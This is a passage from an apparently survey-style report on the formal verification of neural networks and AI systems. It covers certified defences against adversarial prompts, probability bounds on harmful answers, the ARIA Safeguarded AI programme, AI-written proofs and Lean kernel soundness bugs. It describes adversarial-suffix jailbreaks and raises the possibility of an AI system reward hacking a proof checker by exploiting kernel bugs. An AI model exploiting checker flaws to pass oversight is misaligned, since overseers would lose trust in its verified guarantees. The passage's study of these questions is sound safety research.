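The collision-avoidance property about an intruder straight ahead has none of these problems. Its X and ψ are simple conditions on numbers, and the network always gives the same answer to the same input. The proof left out the flight itself, but engineers can describe that with equations for how aircraft move. They have no equations for what a reader does with advice.

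### The embedding gap

Even when people can state a requirement exactly, they state it in metres or words, while the network works on bare numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting problem the embedding gap. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues illustrate it in *Vehicle* with a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. The car must stay on the road as long as the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. A small network takes the last two sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity.

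The proof has three parts:

1. The car stays on the road if its controller obeys a certain rule. Twice the current reading minus the previous one predicts the car's next position. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the prediction plus the controller's correction must be within 1.25 metres of it. (Sensor errors can add 0.75 metres and the wind 1 metre, and 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, which is half the width of the road.)
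2. Any network that obeys a matching rule about its own inputs and outputs also obeys the rule in metres. The software rescales positions from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625.
3. This particular network obeys the rule about its own numbers.

Proof assistants are good at the first part and neural network verifiers at the third. Neither suits the second, so Daggitt and colleagues wrote a compiler that translates the rule automatically. For the car, the translation is simple arithmetic.

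Inputs that are not quantities are harder to translate. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input stored as 1 or 0. Verifiers usually allow every value from 0 to 1, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. Treating "yes" and "no" as separate cases would be exact, but 20 such inputs would produce more than a million cases.

The gap is wider for text. A language model looks up each token in a table of vectors, and these vectors can all lie far apart. Even in 30 dimensions, which is few for a language model, a cube has about a billion corners, so each of the perhaps 160,000 tokens in a vocabulary could have its own corner.

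A small region around a sentence's vectors may contain no other sentence. Any other sentence of the same length differs in at least one token, so it is at least as far away as the two closest token vectors are from each other. Sentences of other lengths have a different number of vectors, so they are also outside the region. The certificates for BERT-tiny allowed changes far smaller than the distance between the two closest token vectors. Each certificate therefore covered infinitely many lists of numbers but only one sentence, the original, and a single run of the model would have checked it.

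A larger region would eventually include other words, but they might not be synonyms. "Hot" and "cold", for example, appear in similar contexts and often have similar vectors, but a model should not treat them alike.

The sentence classifiers in the annual competition partly avoid this problem, because each of their boxes contains the vectors of real paraphrases. Kaulen and colleagues report that the designers suggested a verified classifier could screen prompts before they reach a larger model. The certificate would not cover the language model that produces the vectors.

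### What the standard language can express

In 2025, VNN-LIB, the language for stating properties, could describe only one network at a time. Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out that the one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small image. The language also had no official grammar or precise meaning, and it could not refer to a data set.

In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) fixed much of this. The new version has a formal grammar and a precise meaning, which they checked in the proof assistant Agda. It allows several networks and conditions on their inner values. It can also declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which helps in comparing a model before and after retraining. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new language.

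The language still describes only arrays of numbers. Its conditions compare sums and products of those numbers and join the comparisons with "and" and "or", so they can express "the truck score is higher than the other nine" but not "the advice is harmful". A query also tests only whether an input exists that meets the conditions, not how probable an answer is.

### Guarantees about changed prompts

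Since 2023 researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that are possible today. One kind holds only if the attacker changes the prompt in limited ways. Attackers can sometimes get a model to answer a dangerous request by adding a string of odd-looking tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes a defence called erase-and-check, which runs a filter for harmful prompts on the original prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these harmful.

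If an attacker adds no more than d tokens to a dangerous request, one of the versions the filter checks, with tokens erased, is the original request. The attack therefore fails whenever the filter would have caught the request without the added tokens. This proof works for any filter and requires no knowledge of the filter's internals.

The number of versions of a prompt the filter has to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If the attacker can add up to d tokens, all at the end, the filter has to check only d + 1 versions. If the attacker can scatter up to three tokens through a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, it has to check 166,751. Checking more versions also gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt, and accuracy on safe prompts fell as d grew. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request. Randomized smoothing of prompts has a similar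 limit, because a vote over randomly altered copies covers only a bounded amount of change.

### Bounds on the probability of a bad answer

Other methods keep the prompt fixed and bound the probability of a bad answer. The simplest is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. If none of 1,000 samples is harmful, we can be 99 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.5 percent, but we have no evidence that it is above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful answers to obtain a higher lower bound that is still rigorous, which can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

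BEAVER, a method by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability. It builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

Suppose the model refuses a request with probability 0.7, and the checker passes the refusal. The answer begins with "Sure" with probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 is unexplored. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 0.7 and 1. BEAVER next extends "Sure" and finds complete answers that the checker rejects, with a total probability of 0.15. The upper bound falls to 0.85. If the engineer requires at least 0.9, BEAVER has proved that the prompt is risky and can stop without exploring the rest.

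BEAVER can prove a prompt risky once it finds bad answers whose total probability exceeds the limit, but proving a prompt safe takes more work because it has to account for nearly all the probability. This is difficult for long answers because the probability is spread over so many of them. If every token had just two equally likely continuations, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, looking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text. It proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. BEAVER's bounds are sound for the chosen checker, and they apply to far larger models than bound propagation can handle. But each bound covers only one prompt, so these results don't mean that verification has caught up with the models in use.

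Researchers can extend such results to many prompts by sampling prompts at random from a defined collection. Wadhwa and colleagues wrapped requests in system prompts (instructions that come before the user's text) designed to mislead the model. For every model and task, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the collection was risky. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe answer for ten prompts, each combined with 50 random jailbreaks (texts meant to get around a model's safety training). For Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, that probability was at most 21 percent on three prompts, at least 75 percent on six, and between 54 and 100 percent on the last.

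This kind of guarantee applies to the collection of prompts as a whole. It is useful for comparing models, but an attacker can look for the worst prompt in the collection or write one outside it.

### Checking every short continuation

Model checkers, which explore every path through a system, can explore a language model's possible texts if there are few enough of them. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping at a set share of the probability or a maximum number of tokens. All other continuations go into a single "other" state. A model checker then computes the exact probability that the remaining texts have some property, such as containing more male than female terms.

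In most tests the texts were two to five tokens long. When Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" with five tokens, the tool built about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. The continuation had a 3.7 percent probability of leaning male and a 0.3 percent probability of leaning female. In another test, the larger of two Gemma models continued the opening of *Lolita* with text very close to the original 33 percent of the time, and the smaller one did so 6 percent of the time.

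The answers are exact only for the texts that the tool keeps. In the Mistral test, it aimed to keep 80 percent of the probability at each step, which over five steps can leave as little as 33 percent (0.8⁵). In the longest test, with ten tokens and a 60 percent share, it could leave as little as 0.6 percent. A result of zero therefore doesn't rule out the property, which may hold in texts that ended up in the "other" state. BEAVER handles this better by including the unexplored probability in its bounds.

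### A model that chooses actions

When a model acts in a small enough world, a verifier can include the world in the proof. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tried this with simple games. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of which are holes. A third of the time it moves in the direction it chooses, and otherwise it slips to one side.

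The tool describes the agent's position in a prompt, gets a move from the model and computes which squares the agent could reach next. It repeats this for every square the agent can reach. A fixed random seed makes the model always return the same output for the same prompt, so the model amounts to a table with one move per square. A model checker then computes the exact probability that the agent falls in.

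Four small language models fell into the water with a probability of 96 to 98 percent, compared with 18 percent for a network trained for the game. Mistral-7B's probability was 0, but only because it could reach just four squares. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so Mistral-7B could not reach it either.

Here ψ is easy to write because the researchers specified the whole environment, including the probability of slipping. The method can examine the language model by running it on every possible prompt, because there are so few. The method requires a model without memory. It would not work for an assistant that reads email, because nobody can list every situation the assistant might meet.

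### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

A verifier that can only run a model has to try every prompt in the worst case. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, hope to avoid this by translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states and a weight for each move between them. To score a text, the automaton multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing and checking such machines.

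The translation first rewrites one layer of attention as a calculation that processes one token at a time and keeps running totals. The published formula divides by the total twice, but omitting the second division fixes it. The translation then builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has a simple enough structure, a standard method extracts an automaton that matches the model exactly on texts up to a chosen length. Otherwise the match is approximate.

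The table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and beginnings of up to two tokens, it would have about 26 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues say they have not tried the method on a real transformer because of the table's size. The construction also covers only one layer, while Kimi K3 has 93.

### The model proved and the model served

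A certificate applies to particular arithmetic, and the computer that serves the model may calculate differently. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. In the 32-bit format that is standard for neural networks, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. Cordeiro and colleagues note that processors working in parallel can change the order, and that software may choose a different algorithm depending on the workload or merge layers to save time. The format used to exchange networks does not record the order of operations.

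These differences affected the 2025 competition. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers rescored the contest with an allowance of one millionth. Only fifth and sixth place changed, but for SobolBox, the tool in last place, the number of answers marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample rose from 55 to 437.

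Ladner and colleagues explain that an allowance can change the property being checked, so one tool may correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes a slightly stricter one. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software versions and required every counterexample's input to lie exactly within X. If its output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still received its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had proved the property. The organisers accept that validity in such cases depends on the implementation.

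VNN-LIB 2.0 requires users to state which arithmetic a query uses. Someone who writes a query over real numbers explicitly accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running program.

Rounding can change a classifier's answer only when two scores are nearly equal. In a language model, it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The frozen-lake results might therefore change on another machine, even with the same seed.

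BEAVER's bounds apply to the model's raw probabilities, but many services adjust these to favour likely tokens. A company may also put its own instructions before the user's text, and the model then receives a different prompt from the certified one.

Tools and memory make X larger. A model that searches the web takes in pages as part of its prompt, so X has to include anything anyone might publish. A model that remembers earlier conversations may receive a different prompt tomorrow for the same question. Each update would also require a new certificate.

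Some requirements on actions are easy to write, such as "never pay more than $100 without approval". A small program between the model and the bank can enforce that limit whatever the model does, much as seL4 kept the helicopter's camera software away from its flight controls. Engineers could prove the small program correct and then update the model without redoing the proof. The proof would not show whether a payment within the limit was a good idea.

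## Provable-safety programmes and AI that writes proofs, 2023–2026

A program that blocks any payment above $100 works the same way whichever model requests the payment. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed controlling powerful AI systems this way. They would require a proof about what the network does and leave the network itself unverified. The plan called for far more formal proofs than the world's specialists could write. By late 2026 AI systems were writing millions of lines of proofs, though mostly about mathematics and ordinary software.

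### Proofs about actions instead of weights

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that an AI system's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They propose guardrails, which are precisely defined limits on the actions that can occur. Even an inscrutable system would have to supply a proof that the action it recommends stays within them. They consider this approach the only one that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

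The idea works because a proof that is hard to find can be easy to check. Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a water tank that holds 100 units and now contains 60. Water enters at no more than 3 units a minute while the valve is open. The system requests to open the valve for 13 minutes and supplies a proof that the tank won't overflow: it will contain at most 60 + 3 × 13 = 99 units. Because the proof doesn't involve the network's weights, checking it takes one line of arithmetic whether the system has a hundred parameters or 2.8 trillion, and the same checker still works if retraining changes the times the system requests.

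*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach in general terms. A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. In the tank example, it consists of the tank's size, its level and the maximum inflow. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in this case that the level never exceeds 100. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The paper's 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, and Christian Szegedy, whose search for adversarial examples led to the standard property that network verifiers check.

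"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) defines a guarantee broadly enough to include more than certificates. The definition covers proofs and sound upper limits on the probability of harm, but also estimates that approach such a limit as the computer runs longer. These estimates may still be too low when somebody has to rely on them.

Most of their case for the approach is a case against relying on tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safety measures within a day. A test result also depends on conditions staying the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars. (Even without that change, the inference is weak. A car that fails once per million miles on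 average has a 37 percent chance of a clean run that long, and the usual 95 percent confidence limit would be about three failures per million miles.)

Testers can put a tighter limit on the failure rate by combining safeguards. If two detectors each miss one danger in 1,000 and their failures are independent, only one danger in a million gets past both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of different models could detect malicious inputs in this way. But independence is doubtful for neural networks, because pictures that fool one network often fool others with a different design.

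### The world model as the weak point

The proof about the tank depends on the assumption that water enters at 3 units a minute. If a valve part breaks and water enters at 4 units a minute, the level reaches 112 and the tank overflows, even though the proof contains no mistake. James Fetzer raised this objection to program proofs in 1988.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely. The industrial record supports this claim for digital systems and, to a lesser extent, for physical ones. It provides no evidence for social systems, because none of the successful projects at Intel, Airbus or Amazon needed a mathematical model of how people behave.

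Where an exact model is out of reach, Dalrymple and colleagues want a cautious one that allows for more than can really happen. An engineer who is unsure about the inflow could assume anything up to 10 units a minute. The proof would then hold despite the broken part, but the checker would not allow the valve to be opened for more than 4 minutes. With a cautious enough model of a complicated situation, the checker would forbid almost every useful action. Bound propagation has the same weakness when its ranges are too wide.

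The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. A tank has few such effects, but for an assistant that answers medical questions, they include whatever readers do with the answers. The frozen-lake experiment with small language models had a complete world model only because the researchers had made up the environment themselves.

Tests also rest on assumptions about the world, so this difficulty does not favour testing over proof. A written world model has the practical advantage that people can monitor its assumptions. For example, the engineer can fit a flow meter that closes the valve whenever the inflow exceeds 3. Monitoring a test's assumption that other drivers behave as they did during the tests requires first deciding which features of their behaviour matter.

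Writing the specification is a separate problem. Dalrymple and colleagues would like a rule such as "never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed". They point to theoretical proposals for defining harm and causation, and accept that neither is easy to formalise. They also suggest learning specifications from data or using several at once, but a learned specification is itself a model that may be wrong in unusual cases.

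Guardrails also protect only against the systems they are applied to. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough if developers around the world do not adopt it. The concern has a precedent in the 1980s, when American agencies asked for computers with proven security but then waived that requirement in their purchases.

### ARIA cancels its machine-learning work

The largest attempt to build such a system was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. It began in 2024 with three parts. The first was to build "scaffolding", the languages and software for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. The second was to train specialised AI systems to use those tools. The third was to apply the results where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in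 running a power grid.

In the autumn of 2025, shortly before the application deadline, ARIA stopped selecting a team to do the machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous twelve months, every leading general-purpose model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR had also exceeded expectations. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme started, since Dalrymple now expected many of the needed abilities to "come online soon by default". When Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

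Nora Ammann, the programme's former technical specialist, later became its director. In *Safeguarded AI*, she sets out the revised plan of May 2026, which moves the £18 million reserved for machine learning, about 30 percent of the budget, to tools. The plan also drops the original political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this has become less likely, so the programme will work on making society more resilient instead.

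The new tools are meant for AI systems as much as for people. Ammann wants a database of models, specifications and proofs in which many AI agents can work in parallel. Some entries would be accepted only with a proof, and adding a fact would not require rechecking everything else. People would get software for examining specifications and assumptions, because everyone has to trust these even after a machine has checked the rest.

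Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over private wires and now use the internet. Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. The revised plan also focuses first on cybersecurity.

A firewall is a good target for proof, though it tests a narrower claim than the programme started with. Because a firewall is ordinary software, a successful proof would show that AI can help verify programs, but not that anyone can guarantee what an AI system does when it runs a power grid. Ammann's plan keeps such physical systems as a later goal, and the programme ends in 2027.

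### Turning crash tests into theorems

Within a year, AI had gained the ability that ARIA had decided not to fund. In September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in the proof assistant Lean. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 11 days of largely autonomous work, in which Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean's users have built a shared collection of more than 270,000 theorems, with over 750 contributors (Lean, 2026).

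A month later Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied Claude to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who are among its authors, also wrote *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

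All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. For each library, developers had already written entry points, small test programs that pass the fuzzer's data to a part of the library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications. A fuzzing test checks that the program doesn't crash on one input, while the matching theorem covers every input up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

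In the notation for networks, f is the compiled program and X is the set of all files below the size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the condition ψ as the program exiting normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). X and ψ came from the fuzzing tests, so nobody had to invent them for each library. Earlier, Microsoft had needed people to write rules for Windows drivers, and seL4's designers had needed a full description of the kernel.

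Trying to prove a program safe can expose bugs that fuzzing misses. Suppose a library copies a name from a file into a space of 100 bytes. It checks that the name fits, except when the file starts with one particular four-byte marker, as only one random file in 4.3 billion does. Fuzzers do better than chance because they track which parts of the program each input reaches, but they can still miss such a case for years. A proof has to show that the name fits on every path to the copying instruction. The attempt fails on the path without the check, which shows where the bug is.

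According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory.

The proofs concern compiled RISC-V code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. Claude wrote them for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, which Leroy used for CompCert. A program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, both put the total at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a billion. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, which took specialists years.

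Comparing line counts with seL4 exaggerates the achievement, because never crashing is a much weaker property than doing everything the specification requires. A version of libexpat that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy the theorem. The guarantees cover 239 entry points, so they do not extend to functions those tests never call. They also assume a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts or runs) and misbehaving hardware among the risks the proofs do not cover.

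A proof about the RISC-V version of a program does not carry over to the x86 chips in most PCs and servers, because the compiler produces different instructions for them. The x86 instruction set is also harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, from start to finish, and believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The work combined AI models with guidance from human experts.

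Claude also proved stronger properties for a few programs in the October project. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, matches the published standard. It then wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and according to OpenNET, the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

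### Specifications become the slow part

Making proofs easier to produce improves only the verifier, one of the three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues require. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI takes over the proofs, most of the difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells such services, which gives them an interest in this conclusion, but other projects from the same months support it.

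Tolmach and Klaus use as their example a short experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming agent. Cherny asked a model to formalise the code of a software kit for building agents, and a couple of prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they object to concluding that the remaining code is correct, because the model had chosen both what to prove and how to describe the program.

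Python shows why choosing a description is hard. Its reference manual does not specify what happens in many odd cases, such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. In practice, CPython's behaviour defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) therefore had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about the copy. An agent that had not written the copy had to approve the result.

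By November 2026 the agents had covered 16 percent of CPython, with 4,071 approved functions and 18,898 theorems. The work led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The theorems concern Lean copies of the functions, much as certificates for networks concern a copy in an exchange format. Tests compare each copy with the original, but a difference they miss could make a theorem false for the real function. Anyone can confirm the bug reports by running CPython, so they do not depend on the copies being accurate.

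Even a correct theorem about the right program may leave out what users care about. A post on kirancodes.me reproduces one of the main theorems about a version of zlib written and verified in Lean. For any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

The theorem guarantees that a user who compresses a file and then decompresses it gets the same file back. But two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also does not cover files that the compressor never produced, which an attacker would send. A proof that the code follows the published format, like the one for the Linux kernel, rules out the first problem. A proof that the decompressor does not crash on any input addresses much of the second.

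### Proofs about nothing

A theorem can also be vacuously true, meaning that it is true because it applies to no cases. If someone accidentally swapped the two distances in the collision-avoidance property for an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, the property would cover only encounters at a distance of at least 1,800 feet and at most 1,500. No such encounter exists, so X would be empty and every statement about all x in X would be true. A sound verifier would report the property as proved for any network, including one that always advises "clear of conflict".

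A contradiction between assumptions is easy to spot when it involves two numbers, but much harder when a theorem rests on a dozen technical assumptions. Any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so an AI system searching for any proof that the checker accepts may use the contradiction before a human reader notices it.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a case from a project that uses AI to translate mathematics into Lean. One formula concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. A check that translated the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics had passed it as faithful. But when reviewers examined the proof, they found that its assumption that the list of zeros was complete contradicted its assumption about their order.

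The project then added an automatic test that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the old proof. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. For example, suppose a theorem assumes n > 5 and n < 3 and concludes that n is prime. A proof that first derives the contradiction would also "prove" the placeholder.

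This test can miss contradictory assumptions, because a proof might use the conclusion in some inessential step and so fail on the placeholder. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes all its checks as imperfect, and they are set to reject some good statements rather than accept bad ones. Network verifiers can avoid the problem more easily, at least when X is a simple set of ranges, by producing one input in X to prove that X is not empty.

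Definitions cause similar trouble. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with an accompanying Lean proof, warns that a definition may be empty or mean something other than its author intended. While working on a further result, the AI agent found problems with two statements taken from earlier papers. One faithfully copied a false claim, and the other did not match its source. Lean could not have detected either problem, because it checks only what follows from the statements it is given.

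In the 1970s, J. Barkley Rosser asked how to show that a formal definition matches an intuitive idea. The question remains open, and AI has made it more pressing. A person who spends a year on a proof has many chances to notice that an assumption makes no sense, but a machine can finish the proof overnight, before anyone has read the assumptions carefully.

### A false theorem that Lean accepted

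The classic reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis was that nobody has to read a long proof if a small program can check it. In Lean, that program is the kernel, which checks every proof, whether a person or an AI system found it.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The proof had no missing steps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was wrong because it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled a complicated kind of data type. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after the report, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes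 in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Lean proofs can also be checked by separate kernels written by other people, so in principle a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every kernel. One of these kernels, nanoda, did not have the July bug. But according to Lean's (2026) release notes, Kumar built a false proof that exploited both the July bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The proof could also get past comparator, the tool recommended for checking untrusted proofs. Lean has since fixed further soundness bugs, including one that let a false proof through both its own kernel and nanoda.

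These bugs cast little doubt on existing proofs, because someone can rerun an old proof through the corrected kernel, and a proof that wasn't written to exploit a bug will almost always pass. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs used Rocq, which has a different kernel. Most network verifiers return only the word "proved", which is harder to audit because it leaves nothing for a second program to check.

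Kernel bugs matter more in the future that ARIA has in mind. Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that a trusted kernel gives AI systems feedback that is hard to "reward hack" (score well on without doing the task). But an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept is in effect searching for mistakes in the kernel too. A mathematician who found a proof that 0 equals 1 would report it, but the guardrails that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would face a system capable of finding such a mistake and possibly motivated to use it. The checker would therefore need to be much more reliable than one that serves cooperative mathematicians. Simpler proof languages, several independently written checkers, and AI systems that look for bugs in the checkers first would all help.

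### What this offers for networks

Claude could prove things about libexpat partly because the code still reflects its programmers' reasons for writing it as they did. For example, a length check comes before a copy because the copy would otherwise overflow, and a proof can make that reason explicit. Trained weights seldom come with such reasons, so Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had to discover them before they could write their compact proofs. An AI system that could both discover the reasons and write the proofs would remove much of the human labour, but it could not find an explanation if the network had none.

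AI has already helped to build a strong network verifier, Vibecheck, but writing the software faster does not tighten the bounds on attention. To tighten them, AI would have to find better mathematics, as it has in other fields.

Ammann sees more promise in neural certificates for networks that control machines. A certificate of this kind is a function whose existence implies the property, and which is far easier to check than to find. Take a machine whose position x lies between −1 and 1 and should return to 0. At each step a small network adds the correction

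u(x) = −w · ReLU(x) + w · ReLU(−x)

For both positive and negative x, this equals −wx, so the next position is (1 − w)x. Let V(x) = x², which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If w is ½, each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value, so the machine keeps getting closer to 0. This argument covers any number of steps, just as the invariant of Floyd's loop covered arrays of any length. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function.

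The same V can remain valid after retraining. Each step multiplies V by (1 − w)², which is less than 1 for every w between 0 and 2. If retraining moves w from 0.5 to 0.7, V is still a valid certificate, and only the check has to run again. If w becomes 2.5, each step multiplies V by 2.25, so the machine moves away from 0 and the check fails.

Nobody can guess a Lyapunov function V for a realistic controller, so researchers train a second network to represent it. AI can therefore take over the search for V, but a verifier must still show that V falls for every x in the region. This is the verification question ∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)) again, with both networks now inside f. Verifiers can answer it for a controller with a handful of inputs, but they reach their usual scaling limits with thousands. The method also needs equations for how the machine moves, so it does not extend to a chatbot's advice.

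The October proofs suggest that engineers could instead verify the program that runs a language model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are just a very large input file to that program. A proof that the program never reads outside its own memory, for any file of weights and any prompt, would stay valid after every retraining. Engineers would first have to extend the method to threads, accelerators and files far larger than 64 megabytes. Such a proof would protect the company's computers from a malicious file or prompt, but it would not rule out dangerous advice in the model's answers.

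## Competing explanations of the lag

AI systems can now write long proofs about ordinary software, but most proofs about neural networks still cover only small networks. Researchers have offered several explanations, and each implies a different remedy. Extra funding will achieve little if the proofs take too much computation, but funding or regulation could achieve a lot if the companies that train large models have never asked for proofs.

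### Four dated cases

The earliest sound result for VGG16 appears to date from July 2020, when Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues presented ImageStars, a way of representing sets of images that a verifier can pass through a network's layers. Two tools in the 2026 competition still use it, according to Ladner and colleagues. The table also lists the lags for the transformer, the vision transformer and GPT-2. Finding an earlier proof for any of these models would shorten its lag.

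| Network or design | Released | First sound certificate | Reduction in size or property | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | September 2014 | July 2020 | Full-size network, but only pictures on a short line between an original and an adversarial example | Just under 6 years |
| Transformer, as a design | June 2017 | Early 2020 | Small text classifiers, with changes to the vectors of a few words | Just under 3 years |
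| Vision transformer, as a design | October 2020 | 2023 | Two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters, simpler normalisation, changes of one colour step | Just under 3 years |
| GPT-2, smallest version | February 2019 | None for its output | Attention in the first layer only (September 2026) | Almost 8 years so far |

GPT-2's row stays open because Zhang and colleagues' results for its next token depend on a sampled error estimate. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a proof about closing quotation marks in a network of GPT-2's size, but that network is a version constructed for the proof, which does not cover GPT-2's own mechanism. The proof also applies only to a declared set of prompts, and the paper gives a counterexample from outside that set. The developers of NeuralSAT, one of the competition's stronger tools, released work on bounds for large GPT models in September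 2026, so this row may change.

The table shows no sign that the lag is shrinking. The two short lags are for designs, and researchers ended them by verifying small examples they trained themselves, while the two long lags are for particular models, which nobody could make smaller. The lag for a new design stayed about the same between 2017 and 2020, and GPT-2's lag is already longer than VGG16's was. If only the original vision transformers counted, the smallest of which had 86 million parameters, the lag for that design would be over six years and still growing.

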